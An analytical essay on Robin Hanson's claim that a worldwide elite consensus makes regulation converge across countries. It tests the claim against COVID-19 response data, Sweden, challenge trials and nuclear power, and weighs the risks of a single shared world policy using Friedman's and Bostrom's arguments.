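# Robin Hanson on worldwide elite agreement and the risk of one shared AI policy

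## Hanson's argument that a world elite sets policy without a world government

Governments often regulate new technologies in much the same way, although no world government tells them to. Political scientists call the growing similarity of rules across countries policy convergence, and they usually explain it by shared problems, treaties, trade or imitation. The American economist Robin Hanson argues that a world elite of prestigious, well-connected people talk to one another, care about one another's respect and come to share an opinion, which regulators nearly everywhere then follow. He set out the idea in 2020 to explain why nuclear power and aviation stalled in so many countries, with the COVID-19 pandemic as his most vivid example. He later applied it to artificial intelligence, which he fears could be restricted everywhere at once.

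Hanson has taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia since 1999, and he writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He trained first as a physicist. He has long been interested in regulation, and one of the four puzzles in his 1998 doctoral dissertation concerned product bans.

### A puzzle about competing countries

The argument began as a loose end from a book review. In *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson endorsed the thesis of J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which is that a change in culture around 1970 brought on the regulation and lawsuits that choked nuclear power and small aircraft. Hall puts the earlier growth in usable energy at about 7 percent a year over three centuries. Had the trend gone on, Hanson reckoned, each person would now use about thirty times as much energy. (Fifty years at 7 percent does come to a factor of 29, but Hall's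 rate is for civilization as a whole, so a growing population would have taken some of it.)

In his next post, *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson pointed out that a change in American attitudes can explain American rules, but not why no other country took up the technologies that America gave up. There are dozens of other countries, and they compete, so when one gives up a valuable technology, the rest should be all the more eager to take it up. Both posts were out by 24 September 2020, when the economist John Cochrane quoted them in *Growth and regulation*, so Hanson's "back in February" refers to the first weeks of the pandemic.

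Two easy answers occurred to him. Nuclear power is close to nuclear weapons, so the major powers may have leaned on everyone else. And reactors and airliners need large scale, which leaves few countries able to go their own way. He grants both some force, but he thinks they can't account for the other cases on his list:

- Radio spectrum. On Hanson's telling, which follows Thomas Hazlett's work, the United States started with a reasonable property system. Herbert Hoover broke it on purpose, so that he could solve the resulting problem by nationalization and gain power from doing so. Nearly every other country copied the worse system and kept it for decades.
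- Aviation, where most of the world copied American over-regulation.
- Human cloning. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against it, and China did not.
- Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. Regulations block most public ones almost everywhere, and insider trading laws get in the way of those inside companies.
- COVID. Public health authorities meant to handle the virus as they had handled others, then switched to lockdowns and masks nearly in unison. They also rejected, everywhere and even as small experiments, deliberate low-dose infection (variolation), vaccine trials that expose volunteers to the virus, and cheap, fast, less reliable tests.

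Regulators everywhere might have agreed simply because they found the best policy. Hanson has two replies. He says that the usual policies, examined in detail, do not look obviously right and often look obviously wrong. He also says that regulators sometimes all changed course together without strong new evidence. The second reply is much better because anyone can check the timing, while the first will persuade only people who already share his low opinion of the policies.

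### How the consensus is supposed to bind

Hanson argues that elites in many countries discuss a topic until they agree, and that authorities then feel pressure to act on that agreement. In his account, regulators who are tempted to do something else have to consider that they would be blamed far more for failing alone than for failing alongside others.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this can be. Suppose a regulator cares only about expected blame, and a failure brings ten times as much blame to someone who departed from common practice. If the common policy fails 20 percent of the time, the regulator will depart from it only for an alternative that fails less than 2 percent of the time. The regulator would reject an alternative that fails 5 percent of the time, even though it fails only a quarter as often as the common policy. Hanson gives no figures, though his whole argument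 depends on how large the penalty for deviating really is.

Experts take part in the conversation, but elites can overrule them or pick out contrarian experts who say what elites want to hear. Hanson thinks only a very prestigious field such as physics can resist this, and mostly on questions elites care little about. If elites change their minds after more discussion, the authorities have to change too, which is why policy would shift in many countries together.

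Nobody gives orders in this process. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hanson described the result as global governance without a global center. He was forecasting where the world is heading, and he treated whether he would like the outcome as a separate question.

Hanson explained the difference between elites and experts most plainly in an interview with Brian Beckcom, a lawyer and podcast host. The economist Arnold Kling published excerpts. Hanson distinguishes experts, who have expertise, from elites, who have influence, and treats the two groups as playing different games with different rules and some of the same players. Elites often pretend to be experts, he says, and most experts, including Nobel laureates, would join the elite game if they could. He told Beckcom that when the pandemic began, experts had a standard view of masks, quarantines and travel bans that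 went back decades. By his account, elites then "went wild" talking about the subject and reached a different view, and the experts immediately gave way. Records from 2020 can help test whether the elites changed course before the experts did.

Cochrane found the argument attractive and compared the world elite to large American companies, which also take very similar public positions. The economist Bryan Caplan had suggested that discrimination law is the hidden reason for the companies' agreement. Cochrane noted that such legal pressure does not cross borders so easily, so the wish to belong to the elite must explain more of the agreement worldwide. He also saw a implication for climate policy that Hanson had not discussed. If regulatory ideas, good or bad, can spread among the world's elites, a California ban on gasoline cars might be worthwhile even while China builds coal plants, though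 people often call it pointless.

In a note he added to the post the same day, Hanson wrote that the world tries far fewer alternatives than it should, and so is slow to find out what works. His complaint is partly personal, since he has spent much of his career proposing new institutions and wants somebody to run trials of them. The range of opinions that people can respectably voice (the Overton window) is about the same in every country, so people who cannot get a hearing for an idea at home will not get one abroad either.

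In a second added note, Hanson credits the economist John Nye with a different point, which complicates the main argument. Only a few countries can pursue a technology at first, and they write the first rules. When others catch up, cautious regulators are reluctant to defy a standard already in wide use. This is policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a policy makes others more likely to adopt it, and it doesn't require a world elite. It seems to explain spectrum and aviation better than elite conversation does, since Hanson himself says that other countries copied the United States in both cases. But diffusion can't explain a sudden reversal by everyone at once. Of the cases on his list, only COVID clearly involved such a reversal, so his argument depends more on the pandemic than the length of the list suggests.

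### Foragers, farmers and the date of the change

The word "forager" in the title comes from Hanson's broader theory of human attitudes. Hunter-gatherer bands were egalitarian and settled matters by talking until they agreed, while farming societies lived by stricter norms. According to *Less is More*, a profile of Hanson's ideas in the student magazine The Politic, foragers want the world to adapt to them, whereas farmers were more compliant and changed their culture to suit farming. Hanson thinks people have drifted back toward forager habits over the last few centuries as they have come to feel rich and safe.

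Hanson compares the world elite to a forager band on a vast scale. When a band had a problem, its members gossiped about it until they reached a consensus, and then everyone went along because refusing meant losing status. There were no formal rules. Members appeared to have an equal say, but some had far more prestige and so far more influence. Hanson sees the same gap today, when elites describe the system as democratic and say its opponents "undermine" it, although influence within it is very unequal.

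The comparison describes well how a consensus can bind people without any law, but it gives less reason to expect the consensus to be sound or unsound. Members of a band knew the people and the problem they were gossiping about, and they lived with the result if they got it wrong. A columnist with views on reactor licensing in forty countries often has neither that knowledge nor that stake in the result. If anything, this difference supports Hanson's case that elite opinion deserves less deference than it gets, but he does not make the point in the post.

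Hanson thinks the system is new, and doubts that anything like it existed centuries ago, even within smaller regions. The world wars would have made people feel less safe, but the feeling of safety returned afterward. He therefore infers a big jump in the few decades after 1945, which would help explain the change in attitudes that Hall dates to around 1970. Hall's own explanation is similar. He argues that people who took material security for granted turned to love, esteem and self-fulfilment, and that the nuclear umbrella removed the special importance of national strength.

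Hanson already knew the date that all of this infers from his theory, and one of his own examples fits the theory poorly, because Hoover remade American spectrum policy in the 1920s, before the jump. Hanson can answer that the drift was gradual, or that spectrum policy spread by Nye's route. Either answer is reasonable, but if he gives the second, spectrum policy is no longer an example of the world elite's influence.

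The theory predicts that policy varies far more over time than between countries. If someone scored how strict every country's rules on some technology were in each year, Hanson would expect the worldwide average to move a lot over the decades, with most countries close to it in any single year. This prediction could turn out false, but confirming it would be only weak evidence for the theory, because a new virus or a new kind of reactor also changes the problem for every country at the same time. Hanson concluded that his own reforms may have to wait for fashion to change, or for forager values to collapse, as he expects them to in the future economy of brain emulations described in his book *The Age of Em*.

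### Why elites would rather have officials decide

Elites press regulators, but it is not obvious why they would want regulators to hold so much power. Hanson took this up in *Explaining Regulation*, a post from later in the pandemic, when people were already arguing over vaccine distribution. He asks the reader to imagine that private parties had made the main decisions. In this scenario, vaccine makers test, price and distribute vaccines as they like, and airlines set their own limits on travel. Contact tracing makes it possible to sue people who behave recklessly, and the government only taxes and subsidizes.

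Elites would have hated this, he says, because companies, unlike officials, do not visibly do what elites tell them. People count as elite partly because the world is seen to take their advice. Hanson thinks the motive is mostly unconscious, and that elites feel only that the matter is too important for anyone to ignore them.

Hanson also argues that elites assign blame unevenly. When a private decision goes wrong, they call for punishment, even of people who met the legal standards of the time, but hardly anyone calls for an extra reward when one goes right. (His examples are opioids, subprime loans, cigarettes and nuclear power.) When officials follow elite advice and it goes wrong, people excuse the result on the grounds that uncertainty is real and good decisions can turn out badly. A company may well therefore prefer to let a government agency decide, even if the agency will decide less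 well. Rules also accumulate over time, because elites respond to accidents by calling for more action or oversight but almost never respond to a long period without accidents by calling for less.

The point about blame is plausible and could in principle be tested by counting cases. The claim about unconscious motives is harder to test, and Hanson offers no data for either. More important for the question of a world elite, the explanation in *Explaining Regulation* doesn't depend on elites in different countries influencing each other. National elites with these habits would each produce heavy regulation at home, even if they never spoke to each other. That would explain much of the pattern that first puzzled Hanson.

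His most recent account, *Why Excess Regulation?* (June 2026), leaves out the world elite and traces excess regulation to war. War selected for large states that could tax and draft. These states then merged local cultures into national ones to win support for their wars. People who felt part of one national community began to meddle in each other's affairs, as foragers once did. Hanson offers this as an explanation for why countries regulate too much, but he leaves open why their regulations would be similar.

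### Who are the elites?

In the comments under *The World Forager Elite*, readers asked Hanson who these elites are. One commenter used aviation as a test. If "elites" means veteran pilots and crash investigators, the commenter would welcome as much of their influence as possible. But the commenter said that the big airlines fight regulation, and that the pressure for new rules comes from bereaved families and their lawyers after a crash, whom few would call an elite. Elsewhere, a reader told Hanson that he is one of the elite himself because he is a professor.

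Hanson describes elites as people with influence, who may or may not also have expertise. He says most are well educated but amateurs on the topic at hand. Society picks them out by what he calls "weak indicators", and they confirm their standing by agreeing with other elites and being heard by them. He says that he and his allies lack the prestige to move the consensus. He never lists the members or gives a rule for identifying them. It is unclear whether ministers and senior officials are members or only feel the pressure, and whether the elites of Lagos and Jakarta have any influence compared with those of Washington and London. Some vagueness is forgivable, since elites have no fixed membership if they are, as Vilfredo Pareto thought, complex networks that keep drawing in new people. Econlib's *Who Are the Elites* recounts this view of Pareto's, who was one of the founders of elite theory.

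Vagueness about who the elites are can make Hanson's theory impossible to refute. If they are whoever regulators end up listening to, then regulators follow elites by definition. Hanson also says that elite opinion wins whenever elites bother to have one, so if an expert body gets its way, the theory can explain this by saying that the elites did not care. Testing the theory would require naming the elites in advance (newspaper editors, heads of foundations and prominent academics, for example) and recording what they thought, and how much they cared, before the regulators acted.

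Several findings would count against Hanson's argument. Regulators might have acted first, with editors and professors agreeing only afterwards. Policies might have converged while elites were still openly divided. Regulators who failed after departing from the shared policy might have suffered no more than those who failed while following it, in which case the fear that holds the system together would have little basis.

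One commenter suggested that rules drift toward best practice everywhere, as species in similar habitats come to look alike. Another replied that selection only favors stricter rules, because regulators are punished for being lax when a catastrophe happens but are never punished for being strict. Together, these remarks explain convergence through voters and accidents, without an elite. On that explanation, each country should tighten its rules after its own disasters. If Hanson is right, countries that had no disaster should tighten at the same time as the country that did, and their regulators should be able to cite little besides what everyone else was doing.

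## What the records of COVID and nuclear power show

Hanson's account of the pandemic implies two predictions that can be checked against the record. If regulators mainly fear standing apart from their peers, governments should have acted when other governments did, regardless of conditions in their own hospitals. If elite talk overrode the experts, governments should also have dropped the experts' earlier advice without much new evidence. The first prediction fits a few weeks of March 2020 well but fits later events less well, and the second is about half right.

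### Restrictions in March 2020

The best record of when governments acted comes from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, for which more than four hundred volunteers coded each country's rules day by day. Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, compared 183 countries and found that most governments moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks in mid-March. Most did so before their tenth COVID death, and many before their tenth recorded case. Later decisions, such as when to lift the rules, were more spread out in time.

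*A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) uses the tracker's index of strictness, which runs from 0 to 100. At the start of March, 90 percent of countries scored 25 or less. By the end of the month, 90 percent scored between 45 and 95. But Hanson gets two details wrong. He puts the turn in February, several weeks before the policies themselves changed, and he says lockdowns and masks arrived together. Mask mandates were usually among the last measures, coming weeks or months after the first.

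The fact that governments acted before many people had died is weaker evidence of herding than it looks. Deaths trail infections by weeks, and by Phillips and colleagues' figures, recorded cases worldwide were multiplying by 2.4 every week, though some of that growth came from more testing. At that pace, a government that waited three weeks would face about fourteen times as many cases. A government that had seen what happened in northern Italy's hospitals could sensibly act on its first few cases. It is harder to explain why countries at very different stages of the epidemic acted in the same two weeks. By June, 72 of them had still not had an outbreak of more than 50 cases a day.

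In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tried to work out how far countries adopted COVID measures out of need and how far they copied each other. They recorded when each of 36 members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, adopted any of five nationwide measures between 15 January and 30 March 2020: school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement inside the country and public information campaigns. They then estimated how a country's chance of adopting a measure on a given day depended on factors such as its own deaths, its hospital beds, the age of its population and the number of countries in its region that had already adopted the measure.

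Each earlier adopter in the region raised a country's daily rate of adoption by 32 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 54 percent. The effect compounds, so five earlier adopters would roughly quadruple the rate. Densely populated countries also acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later. A country's own death rate did little to predict when it would act.

This is the best statistical support for the first prediction, but I would not rely on the 32 percent figure. The number of earlier adopters can only rise, so some of the effect of anything else that rose through March, such as the Italian death toll, will look like the influence of neighbours. Sebhatu and colleagues' main results held when they allowed for the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring a pandemic on 11 March, but that adjustment does not account for a fortnight of worsening news.

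They also found that the effect was weaker when they counted earlier adopters across the whole OECD instead of just within the region. This is awkward for Hanson, because a world elite should care what prestigious countries do, near or far. The weaker effect is what we would expect if governments copied their neighbours. But the two counts overlap too much for the comparison to show which explanation is right.

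The agreement also faded quickly. Phillips and colleagues found that the gap between the country a quarter of the way up the ranking and the one three quarters of the way up grew from 17 points at the beginning of April to 30 by mid-June, three months before Hanson published his post. In Europe, the share of countries with compulsory stay-at-home orders fell from over 60 percent in April to 5 percent in midsummer, while in the Americas it stayed around 60 percent. Governments came to react differently to the same case numbers. The Philippines imposed its first order at 19 cases a day and its third at about 2,500, while Australia imposed its first at about 330 and its fourth at 5.

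Even the early similarity comes partly from how the policies were scored. Hale and colleagues note that Britain and France got the same score for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although only French residents had to fill in a form to leave the house.

### What the experts had advised

The closest thing to a shared plan was WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), which recommends measures for influenza according to the severity of the outbreak. In a high-severity pandemic, WHO would consider masks for the general public and school closures. In an extraordinary one, it would add workplace closures and limits on travel within the country. It listed contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people, traveller screening and border closure as "not recommended in any circumstances", although the detailed text allows small exceptions. Its list of measures does not include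 an order for healthy people to stay at home.

So governments broke with the advice on some measures and followed it on others. The guidance for severe outbreaks included masks, one of Hanson's two examples. Governments had also considered school closures long before COVID. *School closures during the 2009 influenza pandemic* reviewed the earlier plans of twelve countries and regions and found that all of them discussed closing schools, though only Japan, Bulgaria and Thailand said they certainly would.

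Border closures are a much better example for Hanson. WHO had advised against them, but nearly every country closed its borders in some form, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 related border restrictions on influenza*. New Zealand, which then went 101 days without community transmission, could invoke WHO's exception for small island nations in severe pandemics, but most other countries could not. Compulsory stay-at-home orders also went well beyond the 2019 list.

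*Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?*, a paper by critics of lockdowns, says governments dropped the old advice without new evidence. It reports that a search of health ministry publications found no mention of the earlier plans. But officials can discuss a plan without citing it in print, and this plan was for influenza, a different disease. WHO itself rated the evidence behind most of the measures as very low in quality, so little new evidence would have been needed to change the advice.

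There was also new evidence, though it would not have satisfied a careful reviewer. Cases in Wuhan had fallen after its lockdown, and hospitals in Lombardy had filled up. On 16 March, Imperial College London published a simulation that many politicians cited. The paper described its results as very uncertain and predicted that bans on mass gatherings would do relatively little, yet such bans were among the most common measures in the OECD. It also came out in the middle of the rush, when many governments had already acted.

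WHO pushed its own advice rather than simply giving way. It pressed countries to test, trace and isolate (against its own influenza guidance), and in April 2020 it urged those with lockdowns to plan how to end them. Almost 70 percent of countries had compulsory stay-at-home orders or curfews at the time. In its newest influenza guideline, WHO (2026) conditionally advises against stay-at-home measures, and would consider them only for limited intervals in severe outbreaks. It did change its position on quarantine, and now suggests that exposed people quarantine voluntarily when severity is high. If elites did overrule the experts on lockdowns, the experts have since mostly returned to their old view.

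### Sweden and the other holdouts

Sweden is the best-known exception. Florida and Mellander (2021) point out in *The geography of COVID-19 in Sweden* that it imposed no mandatory lockdown in the first wave. Its public agencies are unusually independent of ministers, and its health agency relied mainly on advice and voluntary compliance.

The gap between Sweden and its neighbours depends on the date. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the timing of government response* reports the Oxford tracker's broader index, which also counts testing and income support. On 16 March, Sweden scored 22, while Denmark, Finland and Norway scored between 57 and 66. By 15 April, Sweden had reached 65, slightly above Finland. Because the index includes these other measures, Sweden could catch up without ever ordering people to stay at home.

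Researchers still disagree about whether Sweden's choice led to more deaths. In 2020, deaths there ran well above normal, while those in Denmark, Finland and Norway stayed fairly close to it. Over longer periods, the gap depends heavily on the method. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators estimated yearly excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at about 91 per 100,000 people in Sweden, 94 in Denmark, 81 in Finland and 7 in Norway. Kasper Kepp and colleagues compared the competing Nordic estimates the same year and concluded that this model probably overstated the Danish and Finnish deaths substantially, which would mean that Sweden again did worse than its neighbours. However, official statistics for the whole period from 2020 to 2022 put Sweden's excess deaths among the lowest in Europe.

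Critics therefore compare Sweden with its neighbours in the first year, and defenders compare it with Europe over three years. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the law, because many Swedes stayed at home without an order. Sweden's own Corona Commission judged in 2022 that the voluntary approach had been broadly right, though it faulted the government for doing too little early on. Hanson's argument depends on a heavy penalty for countries that deviate and fail. The commission's mild verdict counts a little against that, though it is unclear whether Sweden did fail, and the foreign press was much harsher.

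Other holdouts got less attention. Seven countries never passed 50 on the strictness index in the first year, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *What we learned from tracking every COVID-19 policy in the world*. Nicaragua, Burundi, Belarus, Kiribati and Tanzania had the lowest averages. Most of these had strongman governments that cared little what editors and professors abroad thought of them, as Hanson would expect. But Eritrea and Venezuela, whose rulers also care little about that approval, were among the five strictest countries.

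### Cheap tests and challenge trials

The accuracy of Hanson's claim that authorities had rejected cheap tests, challenge trials and variolation "everywhere" depends on when he wrote it. *Our Past*, Arjun Panickssery's online collection of Hanson's essays, dates the post to 22 September 2020.

Hanson was already wrong about tests. India approved a rapid antigen test in June 2020 and was soon using such tests on a huge scale. In August, the FDA authorized a five-dollar test that gave a result in fifteen minutes. He may have meant frequent home testing without a prescription, which regulators were still holding back, but he didn't say so.

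Slovakia went much further about five weeks after the post, when it offered rapid tests to most of its population and told anyone who declined a test to stay at home. Martin Pavelka and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that the share of people testing positive fell by 58 percent within a week in the 45 counties that had two rounds of testing. Slovakia had tightened other restrictions at the same time, so not all of the fall was due to testing. The researchers' modelling suggested that those restrictions alone could not explain the fall, and that much of it came from quarantining infected people's households.

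Hanson's claim about challenge trials was correct when he wrote it but out of date within months. Britain announced funding for one in October 2020, and the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021. Ben Killingley and colleagues reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They gave a small dose to 36 healthy young adults, and 18 of the 34 in the main analysis became infected, none seriously ill. But Hanson had wanted such trials in order to get vaccines sooner, and Britain had already vaccinated millions of people by March 2021. His complaint about delay therefore still holds, and although "everywhere" is no longer true of challenge trials, no government took up variolation.

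### Nuclear power

Hanson's puzzle started with nuclear power, on which countries differ widely. The figures below are rounded, and the shares of electricity are for 2024.

| Country | Reactors | Share of electricity | Recent construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 57 | about two thirds | One reactor connected in 2024, twelve years late |
| South Korea | 26 | nearly a third | Still building |
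| United States | 94 | just under a fifth | Two finished in 2023 and 2024, years late |
| China | about 60 | about a twentieth | Around half of all reactors under construction worldwide |
| Germany | 0 | none | Closed its last three in April 2023 |

Readers argued about nuclear power's record under one of Hanson's posts in 2026. Somebody asked which big changes had ever been blocked indefinitely, and someone named nuclear energy. A reader then listed the operating reactors in five countries, using an AI search tool, and admitted not having checked the list. Someone replied that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger. The reader answered that the same is true of most technologies, including trains and antibiotics.

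The reply depends on how much nuclear power countries could have built, and France is the best evidence that they could have built a lot. It got less than a tenth of its electricity from reactors in the early 1970s and about three quarters by 1990, so other rich countries could probably have built far more than they did. But nobody stopped France, so its example is also evidence against a worldwide block. China is a problem for Hanson too, because it is building reactors, as he said competing countries ought to do, and he was puzzled that they weren't.

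His remaining evidence is a slowdown that many countries shared. Reactor construction starts peaked in the 1970s and had collapsed across most of the West by the late 1980s. Reactors supplied about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supply about 9 percent now. Shared opinion could explain the slowdown, but so could two other changes from the same period: electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil shocks, and borrowing became expensive.

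Construction costs are a partial test of whether a common regulatory attitude made reactors expensive. If it did, costs should have risen together in most countries. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more mildly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected in a reply that these are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. That omission is serious because the cost of regulatory delay would largely appear as interest. Still, the omitted interest would have to be very large for South Korea's costs to have risen as they did in the United States.

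Accidents give a cleaner comparison. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and passed a law to close the rest, though the accident had not happened there. Hanson's theory predicts this kind of reaction across borders. But France and Britain, whose elites presumably read much the same news, kept their reactors, and China paused new approvals and then resumed them.

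In June 2025 the World Bank ended its long refusal to finance nuclear power. Its shareholders' wishes could explain the decision without a change in elite opinion, since they can instruct the bank. The United States, its largest shareholder, wanted the change, and Germany, for years an opponent, had softened under a new government. A shift in shared opinion may still lie behind those positions, as more than twenty countries had pledged at the 2023 climate summit to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity.

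### Rival explanations

Researchers who study policy diffusion usually distinguish between learning, imitation, pressure and competition as explanations for why policies spread. Hanson's readers also suggested best practice and accidents. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Governments copy policies that worked elsewhere | Possible for March 2020, though few results were in |
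| Imitation | Governments copy similar or nearby countries, whatever the results | Good for March 2020 |
| Pressure from powerful states | Adoption follows aid, trade or threats | Good for the World Bank, poor for lockdowns |
| Competition | Governments match their rivals, or take up what rivals give up | Fits China's reactors, not Germany's closures |
| Common best practice | Countries reach the same rule separately and keep it | Poor for lockdowns, which soon diverged |
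| Reaction to accidents | Rules tighten after a disaster, most of all where it happened | Mixed after Fukushima |
| World elite | Elite opinion turns first, and regulators follow in many countries at once | Fits the timing of March 2020, but nobody has measured the opinion |

The COVID studies provide good evidence that governments did not act on local conditions alone, but little evidence of why. Sebhatu and colleagues counted earlier adopters but did not account for how well the policies had worked, so their data cannot distinguish a government that learned from Italy's lockdown from one that merely copied it. They acknowledge this and leave it to later research to separate learning, emulation and coercion.

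Sebhatu and colleagues also found that more democratic countries were slower to impose restrictions but more sensitive to what their neighbours did. This suggests that the pressure on ministers came from fear of blame at home. Sebhatu and colleagues quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis making a similar point about politicians whose opponents attack them for inaction and who fear accusations of negligence. Voters and opposition parties can blame politicians in this way without any world elite. But the democracy index also scores freedom of expression, and elites do much of their talking in a free press, so Hanson could also cite this finding as support for his view.

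To separate the two, someone would have to date the change in elite opinion. A researcher could compare, in say twenty countries, the week when the leading newspapers began to call for lockdowns with the week when the health ministry changed its advice, and with polls of the general public. This would not be expensive, because the newspapers of early 2020 are all in archives.

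## Why one worldwide policy might be more dangerous than many

Similar policies across countries could be dangerous in themselves, whatever makes them similar. Hanson's starkest argument for this, in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, is about formal world government. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person has to go about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. Hanson thinks people manage this partly because their minds are divided. In many months, part of a person may want to die, but that part seldom wins over the rest.

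A world government would face the same test for far longer. Hanson reckons that if its mood changed once a second, it would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. In a divided world, when one power destroys itself, its surviving competitors take over its place and resources. Centralizing would still look wise for a long time, and Hanson expects people to do it because a central government solves real coordination problems, special interests can capture it, and ambitious people want to lead it.

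Hanson uses "suicide" to include not only a wish to die but also the many other moods that lead a government to misjudge its situation, refuse to listen to reason and so destroy itself indirectly. He needs this wider meaning because, as one reader objected, no suicidal cult has come close to taking over a country. But nobody can say how often such misjudgments happen, or which of them would be fatal.

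Hanson calls this his tentative best guess for the largest "future filter" humanity faces, meaning an obstacle it has yet to pass. The term comes from his older argument that a Great Filter must stop nearly all dead matter from ever producing a civilization that spreads visibly through space, since the sky shows no sign of alien civilizations. His guess would explain the empty sky only if nearly every civilization united and then failed before it settled other stars. After that, central rule would be very hard, because light takes years to cross the distances between stars.

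### How small risks add up

If the chance of ruin in each period is p, and the periods are independent, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)^n. One of Hanson's readers applied this formula to a world government, using a suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000, as the annual risk. The government would have a 98.7 percent chance of lasting 100 years, but only a 26 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Its chance of survival would drop below half after about 5,200 years.

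The formula assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk instead started at the reader's figure and halved every century, the yearly risks would add up to less than 3 percent, however long the government lasted, and its chance of surviving forever would be about 97 percent. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the risk persisting, and he gives little reason to think that a government could never learn to reduce it. He does expect moods to change faster in future, which would mean more chances to fail each year.

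Another reader objected that governments have ways to keep new moods from taking effect quickly. A new mood may have to last four years before its supporters win a majority in Congress, and opposing pressures usually keep opinion from jumping to extremes. A world government with courts, provinces and a parliament would also be divided, much like the mind of Hanson's imagined person.

How much a delay helps depends on how long moods last. Suppose a ruinous mood takes hold in one month out of a hundred, and becomes policy only if it lasts 48 months. If each month's mood were independent of the last, the chance of 48 ruinous months in a row would be 10^-96. But if a ruinous mood has a 90 percent chance of lasting each further month, about one in 140 such moods will last long enough to become policy. A delay therefore protects very well against a panic but poorly against a settled conviction,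 such as the attitudes to nuclear power that Hanson complains about, which lasted for decades.

### Who bears the harm

Diverse policies reduce the risk that every country fails if countries err independently and each harms only itself. In a hypothetical example, not Hanson's, ten such countries each have a 10 percent chance of making a ruinous choice. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all copy a single choice, that chance is 10 percent.

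On average, one country in ten is ruined whether all ten share a policy or each chooses independently. Diversity makes it nearly certain that at least one survives to take over or serve as a model. Even a little copying removes most of that protection. If there is a 1 percent chance that all ten follow the same choice, the chance that they all fail rises to about one in a thousand, ten million times higher than with full independence.

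Now suppose that any one country's ruinous choice ruins everyone. With ten independent choices, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, while with a single shared choice it is still 10 percent. Ten separate choices would be safer only if the shared choice had more than about a 65 percent chance of being ruinous.

Diversity is better when success can spread. If ten countries try separate policies, each with a 10 percent chance of being much better, there is the same 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds and the others can copy it. With one shared policy, the chance is only 10 percent.

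The economist David Friedman defends diversity of policy on roughly these grounds. If a global monoculture gets the right answer, he argues, the result is only a little better than if countries had tried different things, because the less successful can imitate the more successful once the results are in. If the monoculture gets the wrong answer, it may never find out. Friedman uses COVID as an example, with Sweden as the nearest thing to a trial of another approach, but his example from economic development is better. After the Second World War, orthodox opinion favored central planning for poor countries, and India adopted it. Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore went other ways and became rich, and India later gave up much of its planning. (South Korea had five-year plans and directed bank credit, so the example supports diversity better than it supports free markets.)

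Friedman blames the monoculture on the medical profession, whose members depend on the good opinion of their colleagues abroad for status, jobs and funding, while Hanson blames elites who overrule the experts. If Friedman is right, giving experts more power, as Hanson would like, could make the monoculture worse.

### When one country can ruin the rest

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite case, in which harm spreads. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and some people would have used the bombs.

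Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
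- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output for over a decade.

Bostrom describes other vulnerabilities besides the easy bomb. In one, a few powerful states have strong incentives to strike first. In another, a worse version of global warming, vast numbers of people each gain from doing a little damage. In all three, as in the 65 percent case above, the danger comes from independent decisions, and an authority that could bind everyone would help.

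A world government would help much less with Bostrom's remaining kind, a technology with a hidden danger. He stipulates that even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the harms. A world government would make the same mistake. It might study the risk for longer, since it would have no rival to beat, but no independent authority could overrule it.

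Bostrom does not claim that his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on world government, but he warns that it could be a single point of failure, because a government captured by a harmful ideology might forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way. He also says that stopping all technological development would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. His argument supports global authority over a short list of dangers, such as great-power war and weapons of mass destruction. Countries could still differ on other matters, though it would be hard to keep such an authority from expanding beyond its list.

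Hanson replied in November 2018, while the paper was still a draft, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the downsides of stronger governance because people already knew them well. Hanson objected that anyone looking for new benefits of governance in the far future should look for new dangers too. He also doubted the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he had not seen a data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. In a later addition, he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in harm by small actors. Sandberg estimated that a Kalashnikov and a nuclear weapon offer about the same lethality per dollar, and noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

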